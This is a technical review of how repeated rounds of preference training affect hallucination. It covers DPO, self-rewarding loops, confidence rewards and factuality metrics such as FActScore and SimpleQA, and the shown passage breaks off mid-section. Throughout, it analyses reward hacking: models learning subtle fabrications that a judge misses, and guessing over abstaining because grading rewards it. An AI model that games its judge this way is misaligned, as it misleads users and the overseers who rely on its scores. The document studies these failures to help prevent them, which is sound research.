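# Factual accuracy and hallucination under repeated rounds of preference optimization

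## Preference training in rounds and the counting of factual errors

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers. The model writes several answers to the same request, a judge ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked answers more probable and the lower-ranked ones less so. The judge can be a person, a separate model, or the model being trained. Developers often repeat this cycle, called a *round*, using the updated model to write the next batch of answers.

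Language models also produce *hallucinations*, which are statements presented as fact that are false or, where the model had a source to work from, unsupported by that source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The question is whether errors like this become more or less frequent over the rounds.

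Preference training could reduce factual errors or increase them. A judge that recognises a false statement will mark it down, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a judge that does not check facts may well score a detailed false answer above a short true one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, that a reward model trained to imitate their ratings learns the same preference, and that a language model trained to score well with that reward model drifts towards detailed fabrication. Repetition could magnify either effect, because each round trains on preferences among answers that the previous round has already shaped.

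### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect requests with good answers, often written by people, and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. These examples give the model answers to imitate but no information about which answers are worse. A *preference pair* adds that information. It consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser).

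The older way to use such pairs was to fit a reward model that gives each answer a numerical reward, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. A penalty keeps the language model from straying too far from a *reference model*, normally a frozen earlier copy of it. In the Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to preferences, the probability that the judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

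Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one step can replace both stages. The best possible model under the penalised objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, that formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The awkward rescaling term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

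$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. $h(y)$ is how far the log-probability of $y$ has moved from the reference model's. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference model, and 0.1 is a common choice. Training lowers the loss, and the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most weight in each update.

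Before training, the model equals its reference, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the winner by 5 and lowers that of the loser by 5, the gap is 10, which $\beta = 0.1$ scales to 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. If the winner instead falls by 5 and the loser by 15, the loss is again 0.31, because it depends only on the gap.

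In practice, DPO can make even the preferred answers less probable. *CoRe* (2026) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites video-search queries, the average log-probability of preferred outputs fell from −20 to −100 over 10,000 steps of pure DPO. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw preferred solutions lose probability in training on school mathematics. They added a term that rewards the preferred solution's probability, and accuracy after one round was 73.1%, against 61.8% for plain DPO. When the preferred and rejected answers both become less probable, other answers, which no judge has scored, must become more probable. The loss has no term for truth, so truth can affect training only through the judge's decision about which answer is $y_w$.

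### One self-rewarding round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a loop in which the model in training is also the judge. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model released by Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The result, $M_1$, then went through this procedure:

1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts, imitating a handful of examples.
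2. $M_1$ writes four answers to each prompt. Random sampling makes them differ.
3. $M_1$ grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the average becomes the score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring becomes $y_l$. A prompt whose best and worst scores are equal drops out.
5. DPO on the resulting 3,964 pairs turns $M_1$ into $M_2$.

$M_2$ then wrote and graded its own answers, which yielded 6,942 pairs for training $M_3$. (GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to its predecessor's, and the answers grew longer.)

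Suppose the four answers to a question about a minor composer score 4.3, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.7. Training uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If the top answer mentions an invented prize, training makes that claim more probable along with the rest of the text, because DPO works on whole answers and cannot separate an error from the good writing around it.

The outcome therefore depends on the grading instructions. Yuan and colleagues tell the grader to award one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for usefulness, for clear organisation, and for an expert, insightful answer without superfluous material. No point depends on whether the statements are true. The prompt mentions using knowledge from web search, but the model could not search the web. A grader might still withhold the fifth point from an answer it recognised as wrong, but the instructions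 do not require this. A grader of this type, which scores overall quality without checking facts against a source, is a *helpfulness judge*.

Pang and colleagues use the model that begins each round as that round's reference model, as does the formal account in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026). This matters over many rounds because the penalty for straying measures distance from the previous model rather than the original one.

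### Fixed judges and judges that change with the model

Iterated DPO predates self-rewarding. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with an external reward model that stayed the same throughout. The mathematics loop of Pang and colleagues also uses a fixed but stricter standard, under which an answer wins if its final number matches the known solution.

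Freezing the judge has methodological advantages. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of language models for chemistry, describes an updated judge as a moving target that can destabilise training. If the judge is frozen, any improvement must come from the model that writes the answers. However, a frozen judge can become less reliable as those answers change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human evaluators as the cases it grades change. That work concerns deployed systems, where the changes come from users and policies. In a training loop, they come from the model itself, and training reinforces answers that the judge overrates. This is a form of *reward hacking*, the general term for raising a score without delivering what the score was meant to measure.

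Training against a judge does not always cause drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once, on answers by four other models, then froze it and trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against it. Across 25,600 new answers per run, the judge's stated probabilities of correctness differed from the true rate by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for a more conventional scoring method on the same underlying model. The judge's average reward never rose above the true accuracy. However, these results come from questions with an answer key, which a page of biography does not have.

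The alternative is to update the judge too. In self-rewarding, this happens as a by-product, because the same parameters write and judge the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this is not enough, because if judging does not improve, the writer soon stops improving or starts to exploit the judge. It therefore has the model compare its own gradings and train on the better ones. *J-Zero* (2026) also adapts the judge in every round, and the judge's accuracy at picking the better answer on a standard test rose from 92.6% to 94.0%.

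A fixed judge has the same blind spots to factual errors in every round, so training has many chances to exploit them. When a model judges its own answers, any false belief encoded in its parameters presumably affects both the answer and the grade. Both kinds of judge tend to favour longer answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counters this by choosing the shortest of the answers that score close to the top as the winner, and the longest of those near the bottom as the loser.

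### Rounds of DPO and online reinforcement learning

Many current models learn through online reinforcement learning, which samples and scores new answers at every training step. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Unlike the self-rewarding loop, which uses only the best and worst answers, GRPO uses every answer in the group.

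*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places both styles on one scale, the number $s$ of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Ordinary DPO on answers collected beforehand has $s = \infty$, fully online training has $s = 1$, and rounds of DPO lie between, usually towards the upper end. On this scale, a run of 1,500 online steps is 1,500 very short rounds, whereas Yuan and colleagues ran two long ones.

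The comparison started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 500 mathematics problems, DPO without any refresh reached 53.7%, DPO with a refresh every 100 updates 58.9%, fully online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. On open-ended requests, length-corrected win rates were 53.2% with no refresh, 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates and 83.1% fully online. Periodic refreshes therefore helped a good deal, but refreshing at every step added little more. This partly justifies considering evidence from DPO rounds and from online training together, but only partly, because Lanchantin and colleagues measured mathematics and general quality and did not count false statements.

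### Counting errors in long answers

A biography of 300 words can contain dozens of statements, some true and some not, and a single verdict on the whole would be useless. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each hold one piece of information, and check every one against Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$ is its *factual precision*:

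$$P(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } y}{\text{number of all facts in } y}$$

A model's score is the average over all prompts except those on which it abstained, meaning it declined to answer or said it did not know.

The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is never in dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all facts count equally, so a wrong nationality counts as much as a wrong release date. Human checkers gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT a score of 58%. A language model supplied with retrieved passages can do the checking far more cheaply, and most later work relies on this kind of automation.

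Wikipedia has gaps, and FActScore consults only the page about the person being described. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people check 786 facts using the whole internet. FActScore's verdicts matched theirs on 70% of the facts, compared with 84% for SAFE, which uses Google Search, and 89% for the paper's own method, which combines Wikipedia and search. FActScore typically fails by rejecting a true statement about a film that appears on the film's page but not on the actor's.

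VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only *verifiable* claims, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction, and looks for evidence through Google Search. It also rewards coverage by measuring recall as $S/K$, capped at 1, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is a target set to the median number of claims per answer among the models under comparison. The final score, $F_1@K$, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker.

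An "unsupported" claim is not necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. The published score merges contradicted and inconclusive claims, so a model's measured precision can fall when it moves towards obscure but true details. A small decline in the score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is making more false claims.

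### Short questions, abstention and misconceptions

Short questions with one indisputable answer avoid most of these problems. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, and sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The third category is useful because it can change which model ranks higher. Of two models from 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly and almost never abstained, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly and abstained on 35.0%. GPT-4o gave more correct answers overall, but Claude was correct on a larger share of the questions it attempted (44.5% to 38.0%).

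Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-p$ for a wrong one. Setting $p = 0$ gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, with no penalty for guessing. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive to guess for the persistence of hallucinations. At $p = 1$, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude −7.2. At $p = 9$, an answer is worth attempting only with at least 90% confidence.

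Training can shift a model a long way along this scale. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B for both correct answers and admissions of uncertainty. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about entities of varying fame, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Over *all* questions, about 18% of its responses were right and 27% wrong, which is somewhat fewer correct answers than before and far fewer wrong ones.

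*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. It targets *imitative falsehoods*, which are mistakes a model repeats because they are common in its training text. Larger models did worse at the time, apparently because they had learned that text better. Invented birthdays have nearly the opposite cause. Kalai and colleagues argue that arbitrary facts follow no pattern, so a model that saw a date once or never in training has little to go on and produces something plausible. A preference judge can teach a model to reject the claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck without teaching it any of the birthdays it lacks, so a rising TruthfulQA score does not rule out more invention in long answers. The test also counts "No comment" as truthful,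 so Lin and colleagues report informativeness as well.

More recent benchmarks measure these kinds of error separately. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tests faithfulness to a supplied text, short answers, long answers, and questions about things that do not exist, which a model should decline to answer.

### More informative and less accurate

Suppose a model answers a question with 20 true and 20 false claims before a round of training, and with 25 true and 35 false claims afterwards. The *detail level*, the number of supported claims, has risen by a quarter, but the number of errors has risen by three quarters. Precision, the share of claims that are supported, has dropped from 50% to 42%. The answer is therefore both more informative and less accurate.

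| Answer | True claims (detail level) | False claims (errors) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| After: longer | 25 | 35 | 42% |
| After: shorter | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| After: better on both counts | 25 | 15 | 63% |

The combined score $F_1@K$ can favor either answer, depending on the target $K$. With $K$ at 40 claims, the original answer and the longer one both score exactly 0.5. With $K$ at 30 the original scores higher, 0.57 to 0.56, and with $K$ at 60 the longer one does, 0.42 to 0.40. Since $K$ depends on which models are in the comparison, whether a round appears to help can depend on them too. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, use a criterion without this weakness. They call a change a *strict improvement* only if correct claims increase and incorrect ones decrease, as in the table's last row.

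The model needs no new knowledge to produce the shorter answer in the table. It has dropped half of its true claims and nearly all of its false ones, so precision rises to 83%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that one correct sentence has the same perfect precision as fifty correct facts and is much easier to produce. Word count doesn't measure level of detail either, because false claims also make an answer longer.

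Real models show the effect without further training. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies and varied only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. When the researchers planted a false date in the opening sentence, the rest of the text was as accurate as before, so early mistakes did not seem to cause later ones. The better explanation is that the model uses up its reliable facts first and then falls back on less reliable ones. If so, a judge that favours long answers can lower precision, and one that favours short answers can raise it, without changing what the model knows.

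Abstention can also raise the score. A model with 90% precision on a famous person and 20% on an obscure one has an average FActScore of 55%, which rises to 90% if it declines the obscure request. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts per answer with the score. In their data, for example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision on biographies, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per answer to ChatGPT's 37, so it made roughly 60% more correct claims and 60% more false ones.

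## What theory predicts when a judge is optimized repeatedly

The ideal result of one round, as in the derivation of DPO, is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the judge's reward. When each round takes the previous round's model as its reference, the reweighting repeats:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_t(x)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, and $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the judge gives an answer the same reward in every round, the exponents add up:

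$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\Big)$$

So $T$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same ideal result as one round at $\beta/T$. For example, ten rounds at the common setting of 0.1 match one round at 0.01. A developer who repeats a cautious setting can therefore end up with a weaker constraint toward the starting model than they would ever choose for a single round.

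This depends on updating the reference model each round. With an updated reference, probability keeps concentrating on the answer with the highest reward among those the starting model could produce at all. If every round keeps the original model as its reference, the target stays at $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, and further rounds only bring the model closer to it.

Real training only approximates the ideal result, and a short run may end far from it. DPO can also overshoot because its loss uses only which response won. If the judge picks the same winner every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between the winner and loser widens, so no finite gap minimises it.

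Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, arrive at almost the same update from game theory. Their method, SPPO, treats training as a game in which a model competes with itself for the judge's preference:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

The reward is now $\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t\mid x)$, the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to an answer drawn from the current model, and $\eta$ replaces $1/\beta$. This reward changes as the model changes, even under a fixed judge. With only two possible answers, the change doesn't affect the update, because the gap between their rewards stays constant. If the judge prefers A to B with probability $w$, A's win rate exceeds B's by $w - \tfrac12$ however often the current model gives each answer, so A's log-odds rise by the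 same amount every round. With three or more answers, the judge's preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no fixed reward can represent.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from $T$ rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model beats more than half the time. The remaining gap is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the judge decides which model wins each comparison, so if it prefers detailed fabrications, the equilibrium is a model that produces them.

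### When invented detail pays

A model with two possible answers shows what repetition can do to factual errors. Asked about a minor composer, it gives either a short accurate answer, with a reward of 0, or a longer one that includes an invented prize. The judge adds $b$ for the extra detail and subtracts $c$ if it notices the error, which happens with probability $d$. The fabricated answer's expected advantage is $m = b - dc$, and its share $f$ of the model's answers follows

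$$\frac{f_T}{1-f_T} = \frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,m}{\beta}\Big)$$

Fabrication spreads if $b$ exceeds $dc$ and dies out if $b$ is smaller, while $\beta$ affects only how fast this happens. If $m = \beta\ln 2$, the odds of fabrication double every round. If fabrication starts at a 20% share (odds of 1 to 4), it grows to 33%, 50% and 67% over three rounds. A single round at $\beta/3$, with $m$ unchanged, would also reach 67%.

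An error rate of 20% is a plausible starting point for obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues study models that have only been through *pretraining*, the initial stage of learning to predict text. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

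The inequality also gives the error detection rate needed to prevent the drift towards fabrication that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes. Near this threshold, small differences between judges have large effects. If $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, the break-even detection rate is 25%. Detecting 20% of errors gives fabrication an advantage of 0.2, while detecting 30% gives it a disadvantage of 0.2. With $\beta$ at about 0.29, three rounds raise the share of fabricated answers from 20% to 67% at the 20% detection rate and lower it to 3% at the 30% rate.

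Some errors are also harder to spot than others, and repeated optimization favours the ones the judge misses. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are accurate, 15% contain obvious fabrications and 5% contain subtle ones. The judge catches obvious fabrications so often that each round cuts their ratio to accurate answers to a quarter of its previous value. It misses most of the subtle ones, and their ratio to accurate answers doubles each round.

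| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fabrications | 15% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Subtle fabrications | 5% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| All fabrications | 20% | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Judge's average score (in units of $\beta\ln 2$) | −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Preference training makes this model more factual after one round, but by the third round a third of its answers contain fabrications, nearly all of them subtle. The judge's average score rises throughout, and an experiment that stopped after one round would not detect the later fabrications.

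### Overoptimization and retrained judges

Training against a fixed learned reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but human-judged quality improves only for a while and then often declines, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Researchers call this pattern *overoptimization*. An obvious remedy is to collect new human ratings of the latest answers and retrain the reward model before each round, so it can learn about errors it has been missing.

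Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy in simulation. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 70 million parameters, on those labels to serve as judges, then trained a language model with 410 million parameters against the judges for 6,000 steps. They repeated the cycle four times.

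The best results came from training each judge on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the language model from its original version each time. The gap between the judge's scores and the simulated raters' scores narrowed each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. Continuing from the previous round's model worked much worse. The model moved further from its starting point each round and overoptimized again in the second. Its average score from the simulated raters stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newly trained judges.

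The $T$-round derivation predicts that accumulation. Restarting each round from the original model keeps the constraint toward that model at strength $\beta$, while continuing from the previous round's model weakens it every round. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues starts each round from the previous round's model.

The experiment used small models and measured general preference without counting false claims. Its raters were also simulated by a preference model. A judge that learns to agree with its raters acquires their detection rate, $d$, along with their other preferences. If the raters like detail and seldom check it, retraining can bring the judge into full agreement with them and still leave $b$ larger than $dc$.

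### Rewarding the model's own confidence

A confidence reward scores answers by how consistently the model gives them instead of by a judge's preferences. If the model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and each answer's reward equals its frequency, the wrong answer's reward is 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.2$, the first round multiplies the wrong answer's odds by $e^{0.2/0.2} \approx 2.7$, from 1.5 to 4.1, and raises its share to 80%.

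The result of the second round depends on which model supplies the confidence scores. If developers measured them once, on the frozen starting model, the lead is still 0.2 and the wrong answer reaches about 92%. If they measure them again on the updated model, the lead has grown to 0.61, so the wrong answer's odds increase about 21-fold and its probability reaches about 99%.

The same calculation applies to a right answer, which also rises from 60% to 92% or 99%. Over many questions, accuracy therefore moves towards the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer was initially right. Suppose the right answer has 60% on seven questions out of ten and 40% on the other three. Average accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70%, so the loop reduces errors overall.

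The remaining errors become harder to detect, though. On each of the three bad questions, two independent attempts initially disagree 48% of the time, which helps flag possible errors. After two rounds with re-measured confidence, they disagree about 2% of the time.

Published theorems give similar results for *majority voting*, a cruder reward that gives 1 to the most frequent answer in a batch of samples and 0 to the rest. With $\beta = 0.2$, this reward would raise the 60% answer to 99.6% in one round. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained this way converges on its initial majority answer, right or wrong. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a related result for any finite set of outputs with a single most likely one. In *Co-RL*'s analysis (2026), a correct answer's share keeps falling if it starts below one half.

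He and colleagues assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises with every update. A share that always rises could still level off below 100%, so the proof also needs updates that are reasonably close to the ideal one. The results broadly matched the theory when they trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

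A stable majority is less likely for facts that a model has learned poorly, such as the birthday for which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. When answers vary this much, the winner of a small vote depends largely on chance, and a loop that rewards the winner could settle on an arbitrary date. *PowerFlow* avoids this problem by averaging the reward over all possible batches, but its theorem does not extend to real sampling.

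A reward based on frequency changes the model less in such cases. If hundreds of dates each have a probability well below 1%, their rewards are nearly equal, so the update is small. "I don't know" could also be the most frequent reply, and if developers count it as an answer, repeated training would make the model abstain more often.

*Co-RL* proposes having two models label each other's answers to escape self-confirmation. In its equations, the direction one model moves depends on the other's accuracy. A model whose majority answer is wrong can therefore recover if the other model is reliable enough, which it could not do by voting among its own samples.

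### What the self-rewarding guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic theory, in which repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. The reward in its proofs is very different from the five-point grade of Yuan and colleagues. It is the log-probability that the current model gives to the answer, $r_t(y\mid x) = \log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and hence a confidence reward on the complete text. Putting it into the update gives

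$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0^{\,(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

The exponent here grows exponentially with $T$, whereas under a fixed judge it grows in proportion to $T$. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so a wrong answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. The reward also favours short texts, because every added word lowers the log-probability, while a helpfulness judge tends to favour long ones.

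The paper first shows that one round can fail badly if the starting model spreads its probability thinly. Its measure of this is $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is always 50%, $\kappa_0$ is 2, and if it is always 1%, $\kappa_0$ is 100. For $T$ rounds, the main theorem states, up to logarithmic factors:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

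The left side is the fraction of prompts on which the final model assigns a probability of at most $1-\delta$ to its own most likely answer, $y_T^*$. On the right, $n$ is the number of training pairs per round, $c$ is the lowest probability of a top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability gap between a top answer and the runner-up. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and in this sense iteration overcomes a poor start.

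The theorem therefore shows that the model becomes more certain of the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is true. The question with the wrong answer at 60% counts as a success once that answer reaches 99%. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", yet it also presents the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. That interpretation fails for factual errors, because the model becomes certain by amplifying the preference it started with.

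The bound is weak even as a statement about certainty. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks over the rounds therefore starts no larger than the one that remains, and going from one round to infinitely many improves the bound by at most a factor of two.

The bound is even weaker for long answers. If each of the 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's most likely biography has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about $5\times10^{-19}$. The bound would then be useful only with more than $10^{18}$ pairs per round, and Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand. The proof also assumes *realizability*, meaning that the model can represent the ideal result of the update exactly.

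He et al. also explicitly exclude the original self-rewarding method from their analysis, so neither theory covers a model that grades its own answers using written instructions. The condition $b > dc$ is a better guide to that method. The detection rate $d$ would depend on the model's own knowledge, and would presumably be lowest for the false claims it rates as most plausible.

### When preferred and rejected answers converge

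The calculations so far let training continue at full strength. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, identify a reason for it to slow down. They examine the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

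Here $\hat r$ is the gap between winner and loser that DPO trains the model to widen. It is zero at the start of a round, so the factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is one half for every pair. The last factor is the difference between the change that would make the winner more probable and the change that would make the loser more probable. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If the winner and loser become alike, the update shrinks towards zero.

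They also observed this convergence in a self-rewarding run with Llama-3.1-8B. Over the rounds, the representations of the chosen and rejected responses grew more similar, and the difference between their scores, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold.

A fading signal may stop fabrication from spreading to every answer, but it can also leave existing factual errors in place. If all the sampled answers about the composer mention the invented prize, both answers in every pair contain it, so DPO has no contrast from which the model could unlearn it.

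Convergence may also change what decides the winner. If real differences in quality shrink while the judge's preference for length persists, length will decide more of the pairs. A near tie initially carries as much weight as a clear win, because the starting weight is one half regardless of the score difference. Similar answers can still be useful for training because the constant in the theorem depends on the pair. For example, two biographies that differ in one date can teach the model which date to prefer, if the judge knows which is correct.

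Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps the winning and losing answers apart. The loser comes from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. The winner can come from a temporary model, trained one step ahead, if that model produces a better answer. This restores the training signal in whatever direction the judge favours, so it would speed up the spread of fabrication when $b$ is above $dc$.

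### Right-or-wrong grading and guessing

A model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that under right-or-wrong grading, where only a correct answer earns a point, guessing is always the better strategy, however unsure the model is. Abstaining always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and therefore scores more than 0 on average.

The reweighting formula also gives the rate at which guesses replace abstentions. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected advantage of $p$ over abstaining, so each round multiplies its odds relative to abstaining by $\exp(p/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a guess that is right half the time grow by a factor of about 150 in one round. The odds of a randomly guessed birthday, which is right once in 365 attempts, grow by less than 3% per round and take about 25 rounds to double.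 A few rounds would therefore remove abstentions mainly on questions to which the model partly knows the answer.

Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to benchmarks rather than training rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. A helpfulness judge scores answers in much the same way during training.

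Benchmarks can also shape a model indirectly, because developers keep the methods and versions that score well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers are inconsistent. On SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who compares models by accuracy would reject it. When one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

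They recommend penalising errors, as Wei and colleagues also suggest, and stating the penalty in the question. If an error loses $k$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. This works if the grader catches every error, as it can with an answer key.

Suppose instead that a judge notices only a fraction $d$ of errors and gives full credit for the rest. An answer earns 1 point for appearing correct and loses $1+k$ points if the judge detects an error, which is the earlier fabrication model with $b = 1$ and $c = 1+k$. Answering scores better than abstaining, on average, when the chance of being wrong is below $1/\big(d(1+k)\big)$. With a penalty of $k = 9$, the 90% confidence threshold holds only if the judge detects every error. If the judge notices one error in three, the threshold drops to 70%.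 If it notices fewer than one in ten, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better than abstaining.

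## Single-round experiments with helpfulness judges

In the fabrication model above, an invented detail spreads when its bonus $b$ exceeds $dc$, the judge's chance of noticing the error times the penalty. Several groups have measured how often judges notice errors by showing human raters, reward models and language models answers with known mistakes. In fewer experiments, researchers trained a model against such a judge and compared its answers before and after training.

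### How often judges notice factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and a different group to give each text an overall score from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors had a much smaller one, and they are harder to spot than a refusal because checking a detail such as a date takes a search.

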